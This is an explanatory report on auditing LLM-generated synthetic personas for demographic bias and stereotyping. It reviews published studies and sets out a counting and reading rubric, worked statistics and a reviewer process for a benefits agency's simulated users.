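In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, all now old models, to generate profiles of people in 41 US occupations. The prompt named the occupation and the country, and the model chose the person's name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The paper reports over 1.5 million profiles, although the stated sample sizes (10,000 per occupation for each model, except 1,000 for DeepSeek) add up to about 1.27 million, which is still ample.

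Compared with US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, the profiles had too few White workers (by 31 percentage points) and Black workers (by 9), and too many Hispanic workers (by 17) and Asian workers (by 12), on average over occupations and models.

An average like this can arise in quite different ways. A model might add the same surplus of a group to every occupation, or add it only where the group is already common. A regression can separate the two. The simplest version uses log-odds, written logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits the line

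logit(agents' share) = α + β × logit(real share)

across the occupations. If α is 0 and β is 1, the agents match reality. A different intercept α shifts the group up or down in every occupation. A slope β above 1 exaggerates existing differences. For example, in an occupation with 80 percent women, the odds that a worker is a woman are 4 to 1. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.5, they become 4 to the power of 1.5, or 8 to 1, so 89 percent of the agents are women. An occupation with 20 percent women would drop to 11 percent, while one with 50 percent would stay the same.

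Van der Linden and colleagues used a variant in which the intercept describes the group's median occupation. A positive number in the last column below means exaggeration.

| Group | Average shift over all occupations (points) | Shift at the median occupation (points) | Slope, compared with parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
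| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |

The figures for Asian workers show why the slope is useful. Three of the four models had slightly too few Asian workers in the median occupation. The large average surplus came from particular jobs, such as biologists, where Mistral's Asian share was 87 percentage points too high, and librarians, where DeepSeek's was 82 points too high.

The slope for Black workers is below parity because they were nearly absent from most occupations, which left few differences to exaggerate. They appeared mainly in a handful of jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. A slope below parity would normally mean that a model weakens stereotypes, so reporting this slope without the shift would make the near-absence of Black workers look like an improvement.

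The models also tended to choose one kind of person for each job. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral had the same gender, which was not always the gender of most real workers in that job. Women are 23 percent of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85 percent of its software developers women, compared with 20 percent in reality. These errors partly cancel out in a total, so a generator that made every chef a woman and every truck driver a man could still have the right number of women overall.

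The official tables used as the benchmark don't include non-binary people or report combinations such as Black women, so the audit couldn't test whether the models left these groups out. Many workers also count as both Hispanic and White in the official data, while the models almost always gave an agent only one label. Some of the 31-point shortage of White workers is therefore probably a difference in labelling. That difference can't explain why Gemini made 99.9 percent of housekeepers Hispanic.

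The agency's generator draws ethnicity from data, so it should avoid the worst of this. But if a model fills in any attribute that the data don't specify, such as an agent's exact job, the same patterns can return. The agency would see them only by counting jobs within each ethnic group.

### Measuring association without reference data

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) propose the Persona Brainstorm Audit, which needs no benchmark. They asked 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral to brainstorm "20 diverse user profiles" at a time, until they had 10,000 profiles from each model. Every profile included four identity attributes (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) and four social attributes (class, education, occupation and main interest). After merging similar terms, they calculated Cramér's V for each of the 16 pairings of an identity attribute with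 a social attribute.

The same V can mean different things in tables of different sizes, so Cao and colleagues rescaled it. A normalised score of 1 is the conventional threshold for a large association, and scores can exceed 1. For instance, a raw V of 0.29 becomes roughly 1 when the smaller attribute has four categories.

Newer models often did worse. The average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. Larger models weren't reliably better either, as the small GPT-5 nano scored 0.71. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes didn't significantly improve the results. The results were mostly stable between 5,000 and 20,000 profiles, which suggests that sampling error doesn't explain the differences. An agency that upgrades its model should count again, even if the old version passed.

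It is harder to say whether the newer models are really more stereotyped, because the audit in effect compares every association with zero. In the Korean statistics, V for sex and occupation is 0.36, so a perfectly realistic generator would score poorly. GPT-4o made 2 percent of the nurses in this study men and GPT-5 made 12 percent, which is more realistic, yet GPT-5 had the higher score for gender and occupation overall. The prompt also asks for diverse people, so the profiles don't show what a model would produce when asked for a typical population. The scores are useful for finding pairs of attributes to investigate. Cao and colleagues also suggest a maximum score as a condition for release, but this would be risky for a generator that is supposed to represent real people, because the easiest way to meet it is to remove real associations.

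Gender and sexual orientation each had only a low to medium association with social class, but when Cao and colleagues combined the two, differences appeared that neither score had revealed. GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and several other models often put bisexual men in the lower class but spread gay and heterosexual men more evenly. Bisexual women were mostly middle class. These findings are less precise than the audit's other results because they come from heatmaps of percentages, without a V for the combined attribute or any real-world figures. Still, they show that an auditor should sometimes cross-tabulate three attributes, even when every pair looks fine.

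### When there are too many of a group

Most of the missing people so far have been members of minorities, but stereotypes can also lead models to produce too many members of a group, so adding more minority members is not always the right repair. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of such a surplus among people that models invented from personality tests.

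Amidei and colleagues started with 826 questionnaires that GPT-4o had completed in earlier research. Each has 24 yes-or-no questions, some of which measure psychoticism. In the theory of personality behind the questionnaire, psychoticism is a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, not psychosis. Five models read the answers and described a person who might have given them, including the person's gender, sexual orientation, race, religion and politics. The researchers then changed the psychoticism answers to give everyone the highest possible score, left the other answers alone, and asked the models for new descriptions.

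| Model | LGBTQ+ profiles, original answers | LGBTQ+ profiles, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |

Non-binary people made up 89 percent of the new LGBTQ+ profiles from GPT-4o and 97 percent of those from Claude. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high psychoticism with being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models treat these identities as a kind of disorder.

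A milder possible explanation is that the models took the answers to come from an unconventional person rather than an aggressive one, and associated unconventional people with LGBTQ+ identities. The questions include whether marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with, and whether the respondent prefers to go their own way rather than act by the rules. Associating unconventional people with LGBTQ+ identities is still a stereotype, but a different one, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The experiment also used extreme simulated answers that few real people would give, and the effect was large in only two models, both now old.

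A check for under-representation would miss the fault, because GPT-4o's profiles include plenty of LGBTQ+ people. Auditors would find it only by comparing the groups with the personality scores that produced them.

The agency could easily run into this with its extra set of 500 agents in rare or difficult situations. Suppose it asks for 100 people who are angry, break rules and distrust officials, to see whether the chatbot stays helpful. If 60 of them belong to one minority, staff who read the conversations will repeatedly see members of that minority being rude to the chatbot. This could happen even if the main set had perfect proportions and the extra set was diverse. So the agency should also count how many agents in each group have the unpleasant traits. When it has no evidence that a trait is more common in one group, it should spread that trait across the groups in proportion to their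 size.

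## Reading profiles for stereotypes

Suppose the benefits agency's agents pass the counts, with about 300 carers who rent, as there should be. The counts cover only the attributes, but a language model wrote the 150 words around them in each profile. If it described 280 of these carers as tired, selfless women who never complain, every table from the second step would still look perfect, but the chatbot would rarely be tested with a carer who loses patience halfway through the form.

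A profile should reflect its group to some extent, since a carer's profile should mention caring. *CoMPosT* (2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that makes the group recognisable and also exaggerates its defining traits. A simulated carer can mention hospital appointments, but becomes a caricature by talking about nothing else. To judge exaggeration, a reader has to know how much real carers talk about caring, so reading, like counting, needs a human baseline.

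### One engineer, described five times

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, collected such a standard. They paid 141 people in the US $5 each to answer six questions online, including "Please describe yourself" and "Please describe your average day". The survey's introduction did not mention AI. After a detector of AI-written text flagged 15 participants, 126 remained, with 21 to 28 in each of five racial groups and six who were multiracial or other. The instructions asked for at least 500 words per question. Hardly anyone could write that much in a half-hour survey, so most answers were presumably much shorter.

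GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. One prompt gave only the person's race, a second added age, a third added gender, and a fourth added occupation, nationality and relationship status. The 126 people, three models and four prompts produced 1,512 profiles and 9,072 answers.

The researchers began by reading the profiles closely. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues present GPT-4o's descriptions of an African American woman in her early fifties, an engineering project manager who has never married. Given only her race, the model wrote about a grandmother who raised her on "stories, gospel music, and tough love". When they added her age, it wrote about ancestors and jazz, and when they added her gender, it wrote about quilting and cultural heritage. Only the full prompt produced an engineer, but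 her defining trait was resilience, and she was often the only woman and person of colour in the room.

The woman herself wrote that she is a single parent of five who loves her industry, volunteers as a patient advocate and helps young people find jobs. Her immune system is badly impaired, and she spends too much time in doctors' offices. She did not mention her race.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because their prompts included the person's race while the participants only got a question. A model given one fact will naturally use it, and no model could have guessed the five children. But the full prompt also included a career and a family status, and GPT-4o still organised the description around race. The agency's generator will also have each agent's ethnic group in its prompt, so it could easily do the same.

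### Marked words

9,072 answers are too many to read closely, so Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also used a statistical method that finds the words typical of a group's profiles. The method comes from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023). Linguists call a form "marked" if it carries something extra, like the -s on a plural. Scholars later extended the idea to social groups, because American writers often mention that somebody is Black but seldom mention that somebody is White, the unmarked default. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 self-descriptions, 90 from each model for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, and looked for the words that set each group apart from the default.

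The method has seven steps:

1. Collect a batch of profiles from the group and a batch from the unmarked group.
2. Count how often each word occurs in each batch and in all the profiles together.
3. Add the overall count to both batch counts, which prevents rare words from standing out by luck.
4. Calculate a score for each word with the formula below.
5. Keep the words that score above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.
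6. For a combination such as Polish women, compare their profiles with those of each unmarked group (British-born people, and men) and keep only the words that pass both times.
7. Read the profiles in which these words occur.

δ = [ln(a/(A − a)) − ln(b/(B − b))] / √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the word's counts in the two batches after step 3, and A and B are the total numbers of words, increased in the same way.

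Suppose the agency compares the profiles of 200 Polish-born agents with those of 200 British-born agents, and each batch contains 30,000 words. "Hard-working" occurs 90 times in the Polish batch and 30 times in the British one. The method adds the combined totals, 120 occurrences in 60,000 words, to each batch. This gives 210 and 150 occurrences in 90,000 words each, and a score of 3.2. "Pierogi" occurs eight times, always in Polish profiles, and scores only 1.6. A word found in only one batch needs 12 occurrences to pass, so the method is little use for a handful of profiles.

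A word's score also depends on the choice of background texts. If the agency used all 10,000 profiles in step 3 and "hard-working" occurred 1,600 times in them, the word's score would drop to about 1, because the large background would outweigh the difference between the batches.

Cheng and colleagues found "petite" and "delicate" among the top words for Asian women, and "strength" and "resilience" among those for Black women. The words for White people were mostly plain descriptions, such as "blue" and "freckles". No top word for any group was negative.

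They had also tried a fixed list of stereotypes from earlier research. GPT-3.5's White profiles contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black profiles did, partly because the list includes "tall" and "athletic", which the model also used to describe White people. A fixed list also goes out of date. Models have often given non-binary people creative jobs, but Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini put 41 percent of them in IT and software.

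The table shows some of the words that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found with this method.

| Group | Words typical of the models' texts | Words typical of people's own texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | resilience, justice, jazz, atlanta | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, kimchi, heritage | math, anime, student, games |
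| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, arroz, roots | technical, science, god, freedom |
| White | midwest, hiking, honesty, town | husband, home, southern, children |

The middle column reads like a tourist brochure, and most of the right-hand column could describe anyone. But "math" and "anime" would look like stereotypes if a model had written them. They come from only 26 Asian participants, so a few enthusiasts could account for them. Still, a reviewer who flagged every mention of math would also flag some text written by real people.

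A marked-words analysis can reveal repeated vocabulary but not repeated stories. One Polish agent might send money home, another might support his mother in Lublin, and a third might wire half his wages to Gdańsk. A reader would notice the pattern, but the three profiles share almost no words.

### Praise and sameness

The profiles in *A Tale of Two Identities* were also very positive. Software that rates the tone of a text from −1 to 1 gave the profiles of Hispanic people an average of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants' own answers. The averages were 0.77 and 0.59 for White people, and 0.74 and 0.66 for Asian people, where the gap was smallest. A filter for insulting language would have flagged almost none of these profiles.

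To measure variety, the researchers calculated how much the answers within each group differed in meaning. When the prompt gave only race, the models' texts scored 1.68 for White people, 1.39 for Black people, 1.19 for Hispanic people, 1.11 for Asian people and 1.10 for American Indians. People's own answers scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in every group. Only the comparisons are informative, because the paper's formula cannot produce averages much above 1 and the scale must therefore differ from the one described. Such a short prompt would make texts similar in every group, so it does not explain why the White agents' texts varied far more than the others.

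Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the overall pattern "algorithmic othering", meaning that members of minorities are highly visible as members but hardly at all as individuals. They sort it into six harms:

| Harm | What happens in the profiles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Race dominates, even when the prompt includes a job and a relationship status | "Salsa" and "heritage" in Hispanic profiles |
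| Disparagement | Admiration reduces people to their hardships | The engineer whose defining trait is resilience |
| Dehumanisation | Ordinary and contradictory details are missing, which leaves an archetype | The resilient survivor |
| Erasure | Members of a minority become interchangeable | The low variety among American Indian profiles |
| Exoticism | Culture serves as colourful decoration | "Aloha", "abuela", "jazz" |
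| Quality of service | Minorities get less faithful profiles, which could lead to worse products for them | A variety score for Asian people far below that of their own texts |

The list is a good reminder of what can go wrong, but reviewers could not easily use it as a form. Four of the six harms depend partly on the same variety scores, and two careful readers might well classify the engineer under different harms. The questions in a rubric should be about things that a reader can point to in the text.

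### Patterns across many profiles

The models in these studies are old, and newer ones do much better on standard tests of bias. But *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) found stereotypes in all 23 models it examined, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. The models wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as religion, and a situation, such as a job interview. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from the story.

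Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically significant associations in which a trait was at least twice as common among characters with the fixed attribute as it was overall. They found 1,580 such associations, and 247 people in the UK rated whether these reinforced a harmful stereotype. By the median rating, about 15 percent did. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 12 of them also overrepresented Jewish characters in finance.

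A single profile of a non-binary illustrator is reasonable, and the stereotype becomes visible only when a reviewer reads forty like it. This is the main reason to read profiles from one group in batches. An agency whose agents speak Polish or Urdu also needs reviewers who read those languages, because roughly half of the harmful associations that one model produced appeared in at most two of ten languages.

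The agency's generator draws jobs, income and housing from data, so any stereotypes would have to appear in the other details, such as moods, motives, hobbies and ways of speaking.

Such effects are easier to see when only one input changes. When Amidei and colleagues raised the psychoticism answers in their questionnaires, the new people differed in gender identity and sexual orientation, were more progressive in their politics, and were more likely to work in design or writing. None of this was in the questionnaire, so the models must have inferred it from the answers.

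The agency can do the same with Marek, the Polish warehouse worker of few words. Staff change his birthplace to Leeds, leave his age, job and income as they are, and generate the profile again. The new profile should no longer mention money he sends home. If he also becomes chatty and starts to trust officials, the model had tied his reticence and distrust to his being Polish. The text varies from run to run, so staff should generate perhaps ten versions of each profile rather than rely on a single pair.

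### What caregivers noticed

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, asked ten people with close knowledge of people with Down syndrome to review synthetic profiles of the group. The reviewers were four parents, three siblings or step-siblings (one of them also a speech pathologist), a teacher, an occupational therapist and a special education assistant. They used Persona-L, a website that creates such profiles and lets users chat with them. In sessions of 60 to 80 minutes, each reviewer created three profiles, for family, education and employment, and questioned one in depth. They looked for stereotypes on their own before seeing what an automatic detector had flagged.

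The facts were mostly right, and reviewers recognised the visual schedules, the checklists and the love of Taylor Swift. Their complaints were largely about delivery. The agents were always cheerful ("everything has an exclamation point", said one reviewer) and never had a bad day. They spoke in long, polished paragraphs, even when the profile was of a 12-year-old, and each reply followed the same pattern of an answer, a reason and a question. The teacher thought they sounded like job applicants and pointed out that many people with Down syndrome lack the breath control for such long sentences.

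Other problems came from the website's forms, so reviewers who had received only the finished text might never have found them:

- The highest age on offer was 40, because the underlying accounts covered people aged 10 to 40. Reviewers saw in it the outdated belief that people with Down syndrome die young.
- The list of occupations included jobs such as waiter and customer service professional. Some reviewers found these unrealistic for many people with Down syndrome, and one noted that many adults attend day programmes instead of working.
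- The list of abilities was there to draw attention to strengths, but it left little room for struggles, and reviewers doubted that traits such as teamwork and self-advocacy applied broadly.

The benefits agency could have the same problem if its list of housing situations omits sleeping on a friend's sofa. Even a very good model would then not write a profile of someone living that way.

In testing, the detector had an F1 score of 99 percent on Down syndrome stereotypes (F1 combines the share of stereotypes found with the share of flags that are correct). But its examples came from 30 seed sentences that GPT-4 had expanded into 500 more, so the test data closely resembled the training data. In use, it sometimes flagged neutral sentences. It also judged one sentence at a time, so it could miss a stereotype that emerged only from many cheerful sentences together.

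Wu and colleagues report what the reviewers said but not how many profiles had each fault, so we can't tell from the study how common the faults were. The study also included no reviewers with Down syndrome. Caregivers know a great deal, but they may also have low expectations of people with Down syndrome. For example, someone with Down syndrome who waits tables might disagree with a step-sibling who says that only a very high-functioning person could do that job.

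### How teams usually check profiles

Reviews this careful are unusual. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) examined 81 articles on AI-generated profiles of typical users, which designers use to plan products. It found no clear evaluation in 37 of the articles. Among the other 44, 25 used human judges and 12 used language models, sometimes the same model that had written the profiles.

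The human judges often rated profiles for clarity, completeness, consistency and credibility. A team needs to know whether its profiles are readable, but a plausible stereotype like Marek can score well on these ratings.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which simulated users talk to a chatbot to test whether it responds safely to signs of suicidal thoughts. Clinicians decided that 30 of the 100 user profiles should be at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. GPT-5.2 wrote details of each biography, and GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each suggested an opening phrase. Before the profiles were used, clinicians checked the complete list for accuracy and representativeness.

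Within each risk level, a random draw assigned the other traits, such as age, gender, financial stress and social isolation, independently of each other. This kept a model from making the suicidal agents disproportionately poor and lonely. But it also means that the high-risk agents are no more isolated, on average, than those at no risk, which is unlikely to be true of real people. The set is therefore suited to finding a chatbot's faults, but not to estimating how common they are.

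To avoid stereotypes, Belli and colleagues left race out of the profiles and withheld the names from the model that played the users. This probably helps, but the evaluation then can't show whether a chatbot treats people of different races differently. The benefits agency can't do this, because it wants to know how often each group would get a wrong answer.

The paper describes the clinicians' final check in one sentence. It omits the number of reviewers, their questions and the number of profiles they changed, so another team could reproduce the risk levels but not the review.

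### A rubric for the agency

A written rubric makes a review repeatable. Belli and colleagues used one to judge the chatbots' replies, and found that narrow questions, mostly yes-or-no and asked one at a time, produced more consistent ratings than general impressions did. The agency's rubric below has the same form. A "yes" always marks a fault, and reviewers may also answer "can't tell". The examples are invented.

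| What the reviewer reads | Question | Example of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| One profile | Does the text keep returning to the group? | A deaf accountant's profile mentions her deafness in every sentence. |
| One profile | Does it turn hardship into praise? | "Her struggles have made her stronger." |
| One profile | Is the way of speaking wrong for this person? | A man with limited English writes elegant paragraphs. |
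| A batch from one group | Do many more agents than real people share a mood, motive or life story? | 31 of 40 Polish agents send money home, compared with 6 of 40 Polish residents. |
| A batch from one group | Are ordinary kinds of people missing? | None of the single mothers is a student, a surgeon or in a bad mood. |
| A pair that differs in one attribute | Does anything change that the attribute doesn't explain? | Marek becomes talkative when his birthplace changes to Leeds. |
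| The generator's forms and lists | Do they exclude real people? | The housing list has no entry for a friend's sofa. |

To answer most of these questions, reviewers need human texts for comparison. The agency should pay people from each listed group to describe themselves in about 150 words, the length of a profile, and tell them what the text is for. Doing this in person or by telephone is safer, because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had to discard about a tenth of their online participants. Reviewers need to see how often people mention their own origin or disability before deciding that a model does so too often.

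The review could then go as follows:

1. Staff prepare a batch of profiles from one group, a batch of human texts from the same group, and a batch of profiles from a comparison group with similar ages, jobs and incomes.
2. Each reviewer reads the batches alone and answers the questions in writing, quoting the words behind every "yes".
3. Reviewers then compare the paired profiles, without knowing which version is the original.
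4. Staff hand out the list of marked words and any automatic flags only now, because reviewers who saw them earlier might look for nothing else. Reviewers may add to their answers, but the first version stays on file.
5. The reviewers meet and discuss the profiles on which they disagree.

Writing the answers before the meeting keeps a confident or senior colleague from settling the matter early. It also protects the opinion of a reviewer who knows more than the others. If five people pass a batch of Polish profiles and the only Polish reviewer flags it, a majority vote would discard the most informed opinion. The group should therefore hear each reviewer's reasons before counting votes.

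## How reliable human reviewers are

Reading profiles helps only if reviewers flag most of the stereotyped ones (high sensitivity) and pass most of the sound ones (high specificity). The studies below can't be used to estimate either rate for synthetic agents, because none of them started with profiles known to be faulty or sound. They do show several ways reviewers go wrong.

### Fifty-four readers and twenty profiles

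Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025), in *The Impostor is Among Us*, asked ten specialists in human-computer interaction to write one profile each without AI, and had GPT-4o write ten more. Then 54 members of the public read all twenty in random order. For each profile, they rated 15 statements from 1 to 7 and explained whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

On average, readers could tell the two kinds apart and rated them differently. An effect size of 0.1 is usually considered small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

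| Quality | Which profiles scored higher | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Informative for design | Generated | 0.60 |
| Consistent | Generated | 0.60 |
| Positive | Generated | 0.59 |
| Clear | Generated | 0.56 |
| Stereotypical | Generated | 0.31 |
| Believable, relatable, likable | No significant difference | 0.05 or less |

Readers noticed some stereotyping, but they noticed the clarity and consistency more, and they found the generated profiles just as believable as the others. If the benefits agency asked similar readers to score profiles for clarity, consistency and believability, and kept the highest-scoring ones, it would tend to keep the more stereotypical profiles.

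A stereotype is easy to follow because the reader already knows it, and it is consistent because its details all follow from the group it depicts. One reader found a woman's refusal to use a smartphone "consistent with people of older age". Another thought that a gardener who feared technology might be based on a real person because the description was stereotypical. A realistic profile would also lose points for consistency, since the survey's example of an inconsistent profile was someone who seems happy at first and later sad, and nearly everyone is both at times.

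In another study in Amin and colleagues' review, 148 people also rated generated profiles higher for clarity, consistency and credibility than profiles made without a language model. But *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports that a human panel outscored seven language models on all three qualities.

The comparison in Lazik and colleagues' study was also not entirely fair. The generated people were all between 27 and 50 and had office jobs, mostly in technology and business, while the specialists invented a schoolboy, a firefighter and several retirees. People also write stereotypes, as in one specialist's profile of Henriette, 72, who loves baking and leaves the TV recorder to her husband.

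### Nine people and two charts

Cao and colleagues gave people an easier task when they validated their Persona Brainstorm Audit, which scores how strongly a model ties identity to social role. They tested whether a model with a worse score also looks worse to people. Nine evaluators, some of them specialists in diversity and inclusion, compared GPT-5 mini (score 1.13) with GPT-5 nano (0.78) without knowing which was which. For each model, they saw a chart of the jobs it had given to men, women and non-binary people in 10,000 profiles, and rated the bias from 1 (low) to 4 (very high).

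All nine evaluators rated GPT-5 mini exactly one step worse than GPT-5 nano. If they had chosen the worse model at random, the chance of all nine choosing GPT-5 mini would have been 1 in 512, so people can evidently see a difference of this size in a chart. But they disagreed on how bad the models were. Five rated GPT-5 mini 4 and GPT-5 nano 3, while the other four rated them 3 and 2. If the agency rejected every model rated 3 or higher, five evaluators would have rejected GPT-5 nano and four would have accepted it.

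The experiment is weak evidence of how well people detect bias by reading profiles, because the evaluators didn't read any. They saw charts of the counts and had a guide that listed patterns to look for, such as clustering. The gap between the models was also large, at more than a full step on the audit's own scale. No pair of models was equally biased, so the experiment didn't test whether evaluators would report a difference where none existed. All nine answers were correct, but that result is compatible with a quarter of such evaluators missing even a gap this large. Cao and colleagues call the study exploratory.

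### When reviewers agree

Research teams often report that their reviewers agreed with each other. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading when faults are rare, because two people who pass almost everything will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the reviewers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two designers read the same 100 profiles for the agency:

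| | Second designer flags | Second designer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First designer flags | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| First designer passes | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 98 of the 100 profiles. If each had flagged ten at random, they would both flag a given profile 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.89, which most researchers would call excellent.

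Now suppose that 30 of the 100 profiles are stereotyped. If all the designers' flags are correct, each designer has found only 10 of the 30, and together they have found 11. The agency then replaces the second designer with a Polish-born reviewer, who flags the nine profiles that both designers flagged and correctly flags 18 more. The new pair agrees on only 81 profiles and kappa drops to 0.40, but together they have found 28 of the 30.

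A low kappa can therefore mean that one reviewer knows something the other doesn't, that the question is vague, or that a reviewer is careless. The reviewers have to compare their reasons to find out which.

The older study *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025, not the team behind HAG) used GPT-4 to invent people for testing how online adverts respond to traits such as age and income. Two user experience specialists, each with at least five years in the field, checked the profiles and judged most of them to be largely free of stereotyping. Their kappa was 0.88, almost the same as that of the two designers. They may well have been right, but people with such similar training are likely to overlook the same things, and shared oversights would not lower kappa.

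*Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models*, by Salminen, Liu and colleagues (2024), shows how a panel can miss a pattern. GPT-4 wrote 450 profiles of people with addictions. Between them, four researchers on the team rated every profile, and five outside health professionals rated 30. Both groups found little stereotyping, although the health professionals found more, with an average of 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 7. But when the team counted, 86 percent of the people seemed to be American, judging by their names, although the prompts hadn't mentioned a country. Men were more often construction workers and software developers, and women were more often nurses and baristas. The raters had judged one profile at a time, so they hadn't exactly made a mistake in missing these patterns.

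The health professionals also understood the question differently, which an average of their scores would hide. One described Yvette Patel, an anxious schoolteacher addicted to opioids, as the opposite of a stereotype. Another gave the same profile a high score for stereotyping because it read like fiction. A third pointed out that Yvette's story sounded more like an addiction to benzodiazepines, which doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety.

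The paper reports high agreement between reviewers (0.83, on a measure similar to kappa), but only on facts such as a person's age. The team excluded the ratings because it considered them too subjective. Auditors should therefore check what an agreement score covers.

### The reviewer's own group

In the invented example, the Polish-born reviewer noticed far more than the designer did. It is uncertain whether reviewers differ this much in real audits of synthetic agents, because the best evidence comes from other kinds of review.

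Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the closest parallel, a set of experiments with 769 people. Participants saw photographs supposedly used to train an AI system to recognise emotions. In one version, the happy faces were white and the sad ones Black. The researchers then asked whether the system treated all racial groups equally, and most participants noticed no bias. Black participants were more likely to notice it, but often only when the sad faces were Black.

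The task resembles reading a batch of profiles because in both, bias is visible only in the pattern. But the participants weren't auditors and nobody had told them to look for a pattern, so reviewers with a rubric should do better.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a 2022 study of offensive language, compared African American and LGBTQ raters with a control group from neither community. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to eight groups. In that study, 828 people in the US rated 6,822 posts, many of them shown within an invented conversation. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three non-members judged whether it would be toxic to that group.

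Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts. Outsiders more often missed harm that members saw in posts about Asian people, but more often saw harm where members saw none in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. Adding the invented conversations as context reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups.

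If synthetic profiles work the same way, outsiders will make both kinds of error, and flagging too much also does harm. If a well-meaning reviewer rejected every profile in which a deaf person mentions an interpreter, the agency would lose sound agents from an already small group, and the remaining deaf agents would be less realistic.

### Trust in software and tiredness

Reviewers may also rely too much on a computer's output. In the Penn State experiments, participants who saw the system make racially biased errors judged it by those errors and ignored the photographs. When it seemed to perform well, they had little reason to look further. In a related study, Penn State researchers found that well-labelled images made people trust an AI system more, and that some of this trust remained when they saw signs of bias.

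These studies are about trust in AI systems in general, and none tested reviewers on profiles that software had already screened. Still, a reviewer who sees that a detector has passed a profile could easily read it less carefully, which is another reason to hold back automatic flags at first.

The evidence on tiredness is weaker still. Researchers have mostly tried to prevent it rather than measure its effect on ratings. Lazik and colleagues used only twenty profiles to avoid overwhelming their readers, but each reader still had to give 300 ratings and twenty written explanations. Randomizing the order kept the same profiles from always coming last, but it doesn't show whether the later ratings were worse. The researchers on Salminen and colleagues' team each had about 120 profiles of people with addictions to read, averaging 382 words, or around 46,000 words per person.

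Tiredness would matter most for faults that appear only across a batch, since reviewers have to remember the earlier profiles to notice them. The agency could check for tiredness by putting similar faults near the beginning and end of a session and comparing how many the reviewers find in each part.

### Experts, members of the group or the public

Domain experts know facts that other readers don't. The health professionals in Salminen and colleagues' study noticed that a woman who had adopted her son was later diagnosed with postpartum depression, and doubted that teachers could afford a shopping addiction. A benefits adviser would notice if a tenant's rent was impossible for the region. But advisers mostly meet people whose claims have gone wrong, so they may overestimate how typical an agent in constant trouble is.

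Members of the depicted group know what its daily life is like, and the studies of photographs and posts suggest that they notice things outsiders miss. They may also have the most to lose if the agents are wrong. Sometimes others have to stand in for them, as caregivers and professionals did in Wu and colleagues' study of Down syndrome profiles, but asking the members themselves is better whenever possible.

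The main objection is that a few members cannot speak for a whole group. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Whose View of Safety?*. They asked 637 people to rate the harm in 1,000 AI-generated images, with similar numbers of people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. For each group, they divided how much its members agreed with each other by how much they agreed with everyone else. A result of 1 means that members agreed with outsiders as much as with each other.

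When the researchers grouped people by age and ethnicity, ten of the 15 results were between 0.95 and 1.12. A result below 1 means that a group's members agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Black people aged 18 to 27 stood out with 1.39, while East Asian and Latino people aged 44 and over scored 0.83. Agreement was low overall, partly because the researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters. Ordinary profiles might divide people less, but the agency still shouldn't assume that one Polish-born reviewer sees what another would.

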